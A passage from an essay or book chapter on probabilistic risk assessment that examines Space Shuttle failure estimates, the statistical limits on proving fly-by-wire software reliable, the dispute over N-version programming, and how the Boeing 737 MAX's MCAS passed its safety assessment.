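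On 1 July 2026, the NRC proposed offering risk-informed alternatives to many requirements for existing types of reactor too. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the proposal follows a presidential order of May 2025 for a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's rules. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said it would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". He hopes to send the commission a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

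Some of that conservatism may well be wasteful, and a good PRA can show where. In 1991 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards warned that cautious assumptions in both the analysis and the decision could waste resources. It advised making the PRA realistic and adding the safety margin afterwards, when regulators use the result. But if regulators treat a realistic estimate as a reason to remove the margin, nothing is left to cover the accidents the analysts did not include.

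## The Space Shuttle: several estimates of one failure rate

The Space Shuttle was NASA's reusable spacecraft, a winged orbiter launched with a large fuel tank and two solid-fuel booster rockets. It flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two flights killed everyone on board. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke up during its return to Earth on 1 February 2003. Reactor analysts may wait decades for a meltdown to compare with their estimates, but the Shuttle had two accidents within 113 flights. By then, people at NASA had made several estimates of the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew on one flight, and the highest was thousands of times the lowest.

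### Managers and engineers before Challenger

The best-known comparison comes from the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that working engineers estimated the failure rate at roughly 1 in 100 and management at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at management's rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

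Data from earlier rockets supported the higher figure. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Many of those were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature rocket. With special care over parts and inspection, NASA might do a little better than 1 in 100. Each Shuttle had two boosters, so even if each booster had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, booster failures alone would destroy about one flight in 50.

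Feynman made his own rough calculation for the main engines. They had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously about 16 times, with 13 of those failures in the first half of that period. He guessed that at least one more surprise would occur in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for 500 seconds per mission, so this works out to one surprise per engine in 500 missions, not counting known faults that NASA had not fixed.

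Engineers disagreed about the chance of engine failure. Those at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put it at 1 in 10,000, those at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. The Marshall engineers' managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

NASA officials argued that the record of unmanned rockets did not apply because the Shuttle carried people, so "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* describes the same confusion in the safety studies for Galileo, a space probe carrying plutonium that NASA planned to launch on a Shuttle. The first study found that boosters had failed in about 1 launch in 40. NASA set this aside and "decided to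 assume" 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force found no quantitative justification for the change. NASA's Johnson Space Center did its own analysis and put the probability of a booster failure like the one that destroyed Challenger at 1 in 100,000. We can therefore learn very little about PRA as a method from the managers' figure, because officials had overruled the data before anyone could use it in a calculation.

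The 24 safe flights before Challenger could not have settled the argument either. With a true risk of 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 79 per cent chance that all 24 would return. The damage to recovered boosters was better evidence. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the boosters' segments, and on several flights hot gas had eroded the rings. On one flight the erosion had reached a third of the ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

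NASA also had a formula for predicting erosion. Its developers had fitted it to measurements on a similar material, and some of those measurements were twice the formula's prediction. Erosion twice as deep as predicted would therefore not have been surprising, even at normal launch temperatures.

### Why NASA had stopped calculating

Jones writes that NASA gave up on PRA during the Apollo programme, when an analysis put the chance of a successful Moon mission below 5 per cent and the agency's administrator feared that "the numbers could do irreparable harm". NASA tells a similar story in a 2002 guide to PRA for its managers, but introduces it with "Legend has it". Boyer (2018), a NASA risk analyst, also says that quantitative risk assessment was not an option until after Challenger.

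If the figure was that low, NASA had some reason to distrust it. Six of the seven Apollo missions that set out to land on the Moon did so, which would be close to impossible if each had only a 5 per cent chance of success. Jones concludes instead that awareness of the danger made engineers careful, and that their success then made NASA complacent.

NASA relied instead on failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers ask how each part could fail and what would follow. This finds many weak parts. But *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by NASA analysts Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, later explained that qualitative methods made it hard to rank the risks and impossible to add them up.

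Jones thinks this omission caused both accidents because, without an estimate of the total risk, NASA accepted a design that had no escape system and put the crew beside the rockets. He is probably right that the design was dangerous, but it is doubtful that a PRA would have changed it, given what officials did with the booster data.

### The later estimates and the flight record

The 2009 PRA estimated the average risk at 1 in 85 per flight, with a 90 per cent range from 1 in 123 to 1 in 59. Nearly 200 engineers, astronauts and managers contributed to it. The previous version's estimate was 1 in 67. Hamlin and colleagues noted that the actual record of two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65, agreed well with their result.

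The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the analysts knew about both accidents when they built the model, and because they modeled the Shuttle after NASA had made it safer, while the flight record covers all the earlier versions. For a fairer comparison, Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used the same model to estimate the risk of the earlier flights. The estimated risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights. It then fell in steps, mostly after the two accidents, until it was almost ten times lower than at the start. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, report her figure for the first flight as 1 in 12. They also list some earlier predictions, including two they call the Wiggins and Weatherwax analyses.

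| Estimate | Chance of losing a Shuttle on one flight |
|---|---|
| NASA management, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 |
| Wiggins analysis | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Working engineers, before Challenger | about 1 in 100 |
| Weatherwax analysis | 1 in 35 |
| PRA of limited scope, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| Full PRA, 2006 version | 1 in 67 |
| Full PRA, 2009 version | 1 in 85 |
| Retrospective figure for the first flight | 1 in 12 |
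| Flight record, 1981–2011 | 2 in 135, or about 1 in 68 |

Two losses in 135 flights allow only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If the risk had been the same on every flight, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. The managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 is far outside that range, and would make the chance of two or more losses about one in a million. But the interval includes the engineers' estimate and every PRA estimate from 1998 on, so the flight record cannot show which of those was best.

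The retrospective figure may be too high. If the risk was 1 in 12 on each of the first 25 flights, NASA would on average have lost about two Shuttles, but it lost only Challenger, on the 25th. The chance of the first 24 all returning safely would have been only about 12 per cent. This record is evidence against the estimate but doesn't rule it out. Hindsight may have inflated the estimate, since a failure seems more likely once it has happened.

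Benjamin and colleagues also ask what a proper PRA would have shown just before Challenger's last flight. They take the retrospective model and give solid-motor failure and debris strikes the lower probabilities that analysts assign to them today, as if neither accident had happened. They find that the real risk was about five times what such a PRA would have estimated. If the real risk was still about 1 in 12, the PRA would have put it at about 1 in 60. That estimate would have missed most of the risk, but it would still have been more than a thousand times closer to the truth than the managers' estimate. The factor of five depends on a guess about what analysts in 1986 would have believed, and anyone who took Ullian's count seriously would have given the boosters a much higher probability of failure.

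Sometimes the risk rose unintentionally. In the late 1990s NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the fuel tank, to comply with a federal directive. More foam began to hit the orbiter, and in retrospect the total risk rose by about 80 per cent. As with the new catalyst at Moerdijk, a change of material had made part of the earlier record irrelevant. The 1998 estimate of 1 in 234 dates from about the same time.

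With seven people on board, the expected loss per flight is 0.07 lives at a failure rate of 1 in 100 and 0.00007 at 1 in 100,000, so someone weighing lives against the value of a mission could reach opposite conclusions depending on whose estimate they used. Feynman's own complaint was about consent, which does not affect expected loss. He thought astronauts, like test pilots, could accept a risk of about 1 per cent if they knew about it, but NASA had encouraged ordinary citizens such as the teacher Christa McAuliffe, who died on Challenger, to fly as if the Shuttle were an airliner.

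### Which tiles mattered

In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell of Stanford and Paul Fischbeck gave NASA a PRA of the Shuttle's heat shield. More than 20,000 tiles protected the orbiter from the heat of re-entry. Inspecting them all between flights took a long time, and NASA wanted to know where to concentrate.

The paper *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle* describes the method. The analysts divided the orbiter's surface into zones. For each zone, they estimated the chance that a tile would come off, either because debris hit it or because its bond was poor, and the chance that neighbouring tiles would follow. They also estimated the chance that heat would burn through the skin, which is higher for a bigger gap, and the chance that a critical system would then fail, which depends on what lies beneath that patch of skin.

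Some invented numbers show why the last step matters. Suppose that in one zone a tile comes off in 1 flight in 100, the gap spreads in 1 case in 10, a gap of that size burns through 1 time in 5, and half of all burn-throughs destroy the orbiter:

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 flights

Tiles come off five times as often in a second zone, but little underneath is important, so only 1 burn-through in 100 is fatal and the risk is 1 in 100,000. A maintenance crew that prioritized by the number of missing tiles would spend its time on the safer zone.

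The study found that about 15 per cent of the tiles accounted for about 85 per cent of the risk. An average tile in this group therefore carried about 32 times the risk of an average tile elsewhere. According to Carnegie Mellon Today's *Paul Fischbeck's Study Alerted NASA that Disaster Could Result*, the worst areas were under the crew compartment and on the undersides of the wings, close to the fuselage. The analysts recommended that NASA stop foam from breaking off the fuel tank and hitting these tiles.

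They also looked at how technicians did the work, and found that one had been spitting into the adhesive, which made it set faster but weakened the bond. The standard pull test missed some loose tiles, and the best check was a "wiggle test" that only experienced technicians knew how to do. Nobody could have found the spitting in a database of failure rates. The two analysts were doing a probabilistic study, but they found the kind of fact a systems-theoretic analyst would look for.

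As with comparisons between reactor designs, a ranking like this can be right even if the total is wrong, provided the error affects every zone alike. An error about where the foam lands would distort the ranking more, because it would move risk from one zone to another. A ranking also depends on what the analysts include. *Debris is Shuttle's Biggest Threat*, a Space.com article, notes that earlier assessments of the whole Shuttle put most of the risk in the first nine minutes of flight. By 2009 the largest share of the risk, 31 per cent, came from micrometeoroids and space junk hitting the orbiter in orbit.

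### From the tile study to Columbia

NASA followed some of the advice. Paté-Cornell told Stanford Magazine (*Diagnosing the Shuttle Disaster*, 2003) that the Kennedy Space Center did special tests on the zones she had called most critical. She had heard that Marshall attached the foam more securely. Managers at Johnson, however, decided the report was "not a reason to add anything or make any modifications" to tile maintenance. Fischbeck was more favorable, saying that NASA had taken much of the advice seriously but had never completely solved the problem.

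In January 2003 a piece of foam came off Columbia's tank during launch and hit the left wing. Boeing (2003) assessed the damage while the crew was still in orbit and saw the potential for large damage to the tiles. It judged that any damage to the wing's leading edge would be limited to the coating, because the foam was soft. In fact the foam had broken the leading edge, and hot gas entered the wing during re-entry. The accident board, in findings reproduced by Spaceflight Now, called NASA's tools for estimating such damage inadequate.

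The leading edge that failed was made of carbon panels, not tiles, so Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck's study did not cover it. Some early coverage, written while investigators still suspected the tiles, credited the pair with a closer prediction than they had made. Their advice about foam was still sound, because the same foam threatened both the tiles and the panels. NASA had known for more than a decade which source of debris it needed to deal with, but it kept flying after only partly solving the problem.

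### Could anyone have seen the drift beforehand?

Leveson's STAMP model traces losses to safety limits that nobody enforced, and the Shuttle's written rules included such limits. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recorded that the original rules prohibited the fuel tank from shedding debris that could endanger the crew. They required the heat shield to withstand only impacts below 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a one-gram paper clip dropped from a table. Yet by Fischbeck's count, about 25 tiles per flight came back with damage at least an inch across over the first 50 launches.

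The Shuttle kept landing safely, and managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance matter. In STAMP's terms, their process model had drifted from the real state of the vehicle. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already described the same pattern in the O-ring decisions and called it the normalisation of deviance. According to Jones's summary of her work, the managers had mostly followed the rules, including the formal procedure for waiving a requirement.

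Oversight was weak too. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* criticised the Shuttle's safety staff for often accepting critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools for it. Safety offices also relied on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. NASA had spent two decades avoiding numerical estimates of the risk of flying, yet the launch process, Jones notes, required quantitative data to cancel a flight, so an engineer with a well-founded worry but no numbers could not stop one.

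Investigators assembled this account after the accidents, which makes it look more obvious than it was. But Feynman's appendix is some evidence that it could have been assembled earlier, because he also examined parts of the Shuttle that had not failed. The original rule for the main engines required two sample engines to have each run for twice the time NASA wanted to certify. NASA later applied the rule to single components, then stopped counting a cracked turbine blade as a failure unless it broke completely. It ended up limiting some blades to 1,375 seconds at full power, a running time at which inspectors had already found cracks. Feynman found no such loosening of standards in the flight software, where a separate group tried to break each new version and treated any error it found as serious.

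Someone could have carried out this audit in 1985. It would have separated the well-run parts of the programme from the badly run ones, but it would not have shown which of the badly run parts was going to kill a crew. The engines never destroyed a Shuttle, although the 2009 PRA ranked them second, at 1 in 652. An auditor with O-rings, turbine blades and unreliable sensors on the same list would have needed some estimate of probability to decide which to fix first.

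Feynman and Vaughan had both described the pattern in print before Columbia, and the board found that the changes NASA made after Challenger had not corrected it. Jones doubts that correcting it would have achieved much. He thinks accident reports make disasters look more preventable than they were, and that a vehicle of this design would have kept failing about once in 100 flights even under good management. The 2009 PRA gives him some support. Six years after Columbia, NASA still put the risk at 1 in 85, even with less foam coming loose and with inspection, repair and rescue in place.

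## Fly-by-wire aircraft: can one failure in a billion hours be shown?

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, moving the stick sends an electrical signal to computers, whose software works out how far to move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The Space Shuttle flew this way, and Feynman found that standards had loosened for its engines but not for its software. The Airbus A320 brought digital fly-by-wire to airliners in 1988. *Design for Validation*, a paper on building computer systems that engineers can rigorously check, called the step premature. It quotes Brian Perry, head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, conceding that the authority, which had certified the A320, could not fully verify the software.

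### What "extremely improbable" requires

Regulators call a failure condition catastrophic if it would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many of the people in it. American and European rules require such conditions to be "extremely improbable". The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) once defined this as not expected to happen during the combined lifetime of all aircraft of that model. Engineers take the term to mean no more than one in a billion per flight hour, and Sassofia (2024), a training firm, gives the same figure for the European rule. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the figure from a target of one accident in 10 million hours for all systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that, or one in a billion hours.

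The figure is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 1 in 10 chance of a failure that occurs once in a billion hours. That fleet flies roughly 100 million hours. If each of the 100 failure conditions occurred at the maximum allowed rate, the fleet would have about ten accidents.

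For hardware, engineers can calculate the probability much as reactor analysts do. Suppose a part and its backup each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently. The chance that both fail in the same one-hour flight is 1 in 10 billion, well within the limit. But this assumes that someone checks the backup before every flight. If mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, the chance that it has already failed unnoticed averages 0.5 per cent. The rate of losing both is then about 5 in 100 million hours, fifty times the limit.

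The FAA tightened its rules on such hidden failures in September 2024. In *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the FAA acknowledged that the old rules could allow an aircraft in which a hidden failure and one more failure would together be catastrophic. It also wanted consistent criteria for all systems, because fly-by-wire had connected systems that used to be separate, and the separate rules for each could leave a hazard uncovered.

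The rules do not rely on probability alone. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) told designers to assume that any single part could fail on any flight, however unlikely, and to ensure the aircraft could still land safely. The FAA has since replaced that guidance but still applies this requirement. It protects against optimistic estimates, because a manufacturer cannot leave out a backup by claiming that the part almost never breaks. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) also exempts some evacuation equipment from the probability test, because evacuations vary too much to calculate the odds. The FAA asks for particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

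Regulators treat software in a similar way. The industry's guidelines set no error rate for it, because the committee that wrote them concluded that no available method could estimate one with enough confidence. The current version, DO-178C, sorts software by the harm a fault could do, from level A for catastrophic failures to level E for faults with no effect on safety. At level A, developers have to trace the code back to written requirements, have other people check much of the work, and run tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A certifier can check that they did all this, but Littlewood and Strigini think good practice and documentation fall far short of showing that a program meets the one-in-a-billion limit.

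### How long a test would take

Software does not wear out. A program handles a given situation correctly or it doesn't, and failures look random because nobody can predict when the aircraft will meet a situation that the program gets wrong. Suppose failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

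e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/T, or about 3/T

The table shows how much failure-free testing is needed for a given bound.

| Upper bound on failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | With one copy | With 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

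Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* in 1993. They assumed a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, 10,000 copies would run for 114 years on average before the first failure, and they thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies. Running tests faster than real time helps when inputs are infrequent. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to about 16 months. But flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so tests of that length would save no time.

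Airline service provides far more hours than a laboratory can, but still not enough. If Littlewood and Strigini's fleet flew its 100 million hours without the failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 in 100 million hours, thirty times the limit. Even if the true rate were ten times the limit, there would be a 37 per cent chance of no failures in that time. A failure-free record over the fleet's whole service life would therefore not show whether the software had met the requirement.

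Developers also can't reach the target of one failure in a billion hours by finding and fixing faults. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which one program's failure probability per input was 98 per cent after the first repair and less than 1 in 1,000 after the sixth. By fitting a trend to the data and extending it, they estimated that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Frequent faults show up first, so each new one takes longer to find and matters less. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, so strictly speaking the count of failure-free hours should restart from zero after each repair.

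### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as failure-free hours accumulate. Littlewood and Strigini model someone who knows almost nothing beforehand and treats every rate as equally plausible. After T hours without a failure, that person's probability of surviving another t hours is:

P(survive t more hours) = T / (T + t)

If t equals T, the chance is one half, so the software must already have run for a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of lasting another billion. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has a 99 per cent chance of getting through a ten-hour flight and a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting another million hours. This assessor's 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is also 3/T, so changing the statistical method does not help.

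A stronger starting belief gives a stronger conclusion, but then most of the confidence comes from the starting belief. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an assessor wants to show that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but is willing to test it for only 1,000 hours. To reach that conclusion, the assessor must almost believe it before the test begins.

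They also calculate how much a developer's good record can contribute. If a method has produced n successful programs out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92 per cent. But success here means meeting the very high reliability target, and nobody can tell whether the first ten programs met it either.

### Voting between several programs

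Duplicating hardware can turn mediocre parts into a very reliable system, so engineers tried the same with software. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the aircraft runs them all and uses the majority's output. Butler and Finelli illustrate the appeal with three programs that each fail once in a million runs, in a system that makes one run a second. If the programs fail independently, two or more fail together about 3 times in a trillion runs, or once in 100 million hours. If they do not, the system's chance of failing in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

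As with the reactor's cooling pumps, the answer depends on common-cause failure. The whole system fails at least as often as any pair of programs fails together. To show that it fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers therefore have to show that each pair fails together less often than that, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

Extrapolating from a shorter test is dangerous. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures. An engineer who took this as proof that the programs fail independently would calculate a system failure rate of 3 in 10 billion hours, over 300 times too low.

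Before Nancy Leveson developed STAMP, she and Knight tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, separately wrote 27 versions of a program that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They agreed not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of another program that had already gone through several million tests.

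Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 7 in 10,000. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed together. The shared faults were often misunderstandings of the mathematics. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. In their preliminary analysis, Knight and Leveson found that all the shared faults involved programs from both universities.

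Programs written independently can still fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and every program gets a tenth of those wrong and everything else right. Each program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in a million inputs. In fact they fail together on 1 per cent × 10 per cent × 10 per cent of inputs, or one in 10,000.

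### The dispute over the experiment

The main objections came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. Knight and Leveson quote them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Avizienis blamed the results on a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". He and his colleagues thought 200 acceptance tests were too few and the problem too small. He conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. A later UCLA study of six programs had found very few identical faults.

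Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The later UCLA study had counted identical faults, but a vote goes wrong when programs fail on the same input, which different faults can also cause. The UCLA specification also prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the teams less room to differ. Knight and Leveson's strongest support came from a NASA-led group that included one of their critics, John Kelly. The group analysed 20 programs, developed by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected independence.

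Knight and Leveson were right about independence, but voting still reduced failures in their experiment. The *Reply* gives an average failure rate of 4 in 100,000 for groups of three programs, about 17 times lower than for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been roughly 1 in a million, more than 600 times lower than for a single program. Both experiments used student programmers and small problems, so the factor of 17 may not carry over to an airliner. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied.

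What the system does when the programs disagree also matters. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed for long enough. The crew could still land safely by other means. Swedish railway signals also used two programs and turned red if the programs disagreed. Stopping on disagreement requires much less of the software, but it works only if the system can stop safely, and an aircraft cannot safely switch off its main flight controls in mid-air.

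Cost used to limit N-version programming, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again because language models make programs cheap to write. Versions written by one model might well share more mistakes than those written by 27 students, and anyone who wants to multiply their failure rates together will have to repeat Knight and Leveson's test of whether the versions fail independently.

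### Other grounds for confidence

Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by researchers at City, University of London, lets an assessor state only as much prior belief as the evidence supports and uses the worst case for everything else. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that a program has no catastrophic fault and has no view on how bad it is otherwise. After T hours without failure, the chance of surviving another T hours is at least 97 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for someone who knew nothing beforehand. The chance of surviving the next 10T hours is at least 93 per cent, and over longer periods the lower bound falls towards 90 per cent. A short test therefore adds little assurance over a fleet's whole life, and someone still has to justify the 90 per cent.

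Formal proof could be one source of that belief. Using logic, engineers can show that a program meets its specification for every possible input, which testing cannot do. The proof may contain a mistake, although Littlewood and Strigini expected better tools to reduce that problem. They were more concerned that the formal description of the program and its surroundings, which the proof relies on, might be wrong. At Moerdijk, engineers writing a proof about the reactor's controls would probably have assumed that ethylbenzene was inert.

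Another approach is to require less of the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft guidance for British nuclear inspectors that would rule out any claim that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/T rule, about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support a claim at that limit. Other safeguards have to provide the rest of the protection. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where they can, he thinks, developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce the risk.

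A limit like the British one would have ruled out fly-by-wire in its usual form. Littlewood and Strigini did not argue for that, because flight computers also protect against some pilot errors, which may prevent more deaths than software faults cause. But they wanted the risk analysis to use reliability figures that someone could demonstrate. For 1,000 aircraft carrying 200 people each, a failure rate of one in a billion hours means an expected loss of 20 lives over 30 years. At 3 in 100 million hours, the best bound that a perfect service record could support, the expected loss is 600. If the system's benefits outweigh 600 deaths, the decision to use it does not depend on the one-in-a-billion figure, which nobody can verify.

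### Why airliners are reliable anyway

Airliners have nevertheless turned out to be extraordinarily safe, and the sociologist John Downer tries to explain how in *Rational Accidents* (2024). He accepts that neither tests nor calculations could have established such reliability in advance, and credits the industry's history instead. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, so they learn a good deal about the next model from decades of service with older ones. Airlines fly large numbers of similar aircraft, so rare faults eventually appear. Investigators then study the accidents in great detail, and their findings still apply to the next aircraft because it is much like the last. On this view, certification gets much of its credibility from this experience.

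This explains the safety record better than the one-in-a-billion calculations do, but it gives less assurance about a new design. Littlewood and Strigini considered a similar argument and accepted it only if engineers can tell how a change in one part will affect the whole. Engineers often can't do this with software, because a small edit can have effects of any size. There is also no measure of how similar two systems are. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether an automatic landing system is enough like a fly-by-wire system for experience with one to count towards the other. The Boeing 737 MAX was a revision of a very familiar aircraft, and it had two fatal crashes within two years of entering service.

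A technology that changes quickly may still collect the hours, since a million copies of a program running around the clock would log three billion in about four months. But if the developers replace the program after four months, the record describes a version nobody uses any more, and they have no reliable way to tell how much of it applies to the new one. People may also have started using the program for things that the earlier hours did not cover. Accidents are harder to learn from too, since a thorough inquiry can take longer than the version lasts. In aviation, each accident usually destroyed one aircraft and engineers could then fix the others, but if a flaw makes every copy of a program fail on the same day, there may be nothing left to fix.

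## The Boeing 737 MAX: analysing a control system step by step

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle airliner that entered service in 2017 as the latest version of a design from the 1960s. Two crashed within five months. Lion Air Flight 610 dived into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board (DW, *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash*, 2019). Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. After these 346 deaths, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft.

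### What MCAS was for

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, in reshaped housings. Boeing found that these changes would make the aircraft handle differently at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too steep, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Certification rules do not allow the control column to become lighter to pull as a stall approaches. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like the older model that pilots could switch to it without simulator training. It altered the aerodynamics and added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS.

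MCAS acts on the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail whose tilt sets the aircraft's balance. When the pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack is high, MCAS tilts the stabiliser to push the nose down. Pilots can tilt it back using a switch on the control column (electric trim). They can also cut power to the stabiliser's motor and adjust the tilt by turning a wheel by hand. If they use electric trim, MCAS resets and can push the nose down again five seconds later.

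The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but on any given flight MCAS took its reading from only one of them.

### Two flights with the same fault

Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, investigated the Lion Air crash. Its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) traces the fault to a replacement sensor that mechanics fitted in Denpasar on 28 October. A Florida company had repaired the sensor and most likely miscalibrated it, so it read about 21 degrees too high. A test after installation should have revealed this. The engineer said the sensor had passed and supplied photographs, but KNKT found that they showed a different aircraft.

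The aircraft flew to Jakarta that evening. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at lift-off and did not stop. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down 12 times over 3 minutes and 40 seconds before the crew cut the power to the stabiliser. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit helped by warning them that the aircraft was diving. The crew flew the rest of the way trimming by hand.

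After landing, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude warnings but did not mention the stick shaker or the moving stabiliser. The engineer in Jakarta therefore worked on the airspeed and altitude system and released the aircraft.

The next morning's crew met the same fault. The captain kept control by trimming the nose back up each time MCAS pushed it down, then handed over to the first officer without telling him how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed too little, and the nose-down trim built up. By the end he was pulling with a force of 103 pounds, well above the regulatory limit of 75, and the aircraft was still descending.

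KNKT found fault with Lion Air's maintenance, the pilots and the Florida repairer, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia’s devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). But the investigators also concluded that the design and certification of MCAS "did not adequately consider the likelihood of loss of control".

After the crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin pointing pilots to the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes cutting power to the stabiliser motor. The Ethiopian crew cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. When the motor had power again, MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

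### How MCAS passed its safety assessment

Aircraft makers start with a functional hazard assessment. For each function, engineers ask what would happen if it stopped working or acted when it should not, and classify the result by severity. Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning it might reduce control or increase the crew's workload. The more serious classes are "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

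The severity class determined how closely Boeing had to analyse a failure. For hazardous and catastrophic failures, engineers have to draw fault trees and work through the effects of each part failing. They don't have to do this for major failures, and Boeing drew no fault tree for an unwanted MCAS activation. This rule saves a lot of work on failures that really are less serious, but it relies on engineers choosing the right class before they do the analysis that might show it is wrong.

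Boeing based the class on the assumption that pilots would notice the stabiliser moving, respond within three seconds, hold the nose up with the column and then trim away the remaining force. If that was not enough, it assumed they would remember the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing tested the failure with pilots in a simulator.

But the trial was much easier than a real failure. Boeing moved the stabiliser directly and did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the pilots faced no stick shaker or false airspeed warnings. It moved the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees, although MCAS could eventually move it by 2.5. It did not test repeated activations either. Engineers and test pilots had discussed those and decided that several would be no worse than one, because the pilots would trim after each.

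The limit was originally 0.6 degrees, but Boeing raised it to 2.5 after flight tests showed that MCAS needed to move the stabiliser further at low speed. The stabiliser could move 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, so it would reach the end of its travel after two uncorrected activations instead of seven.

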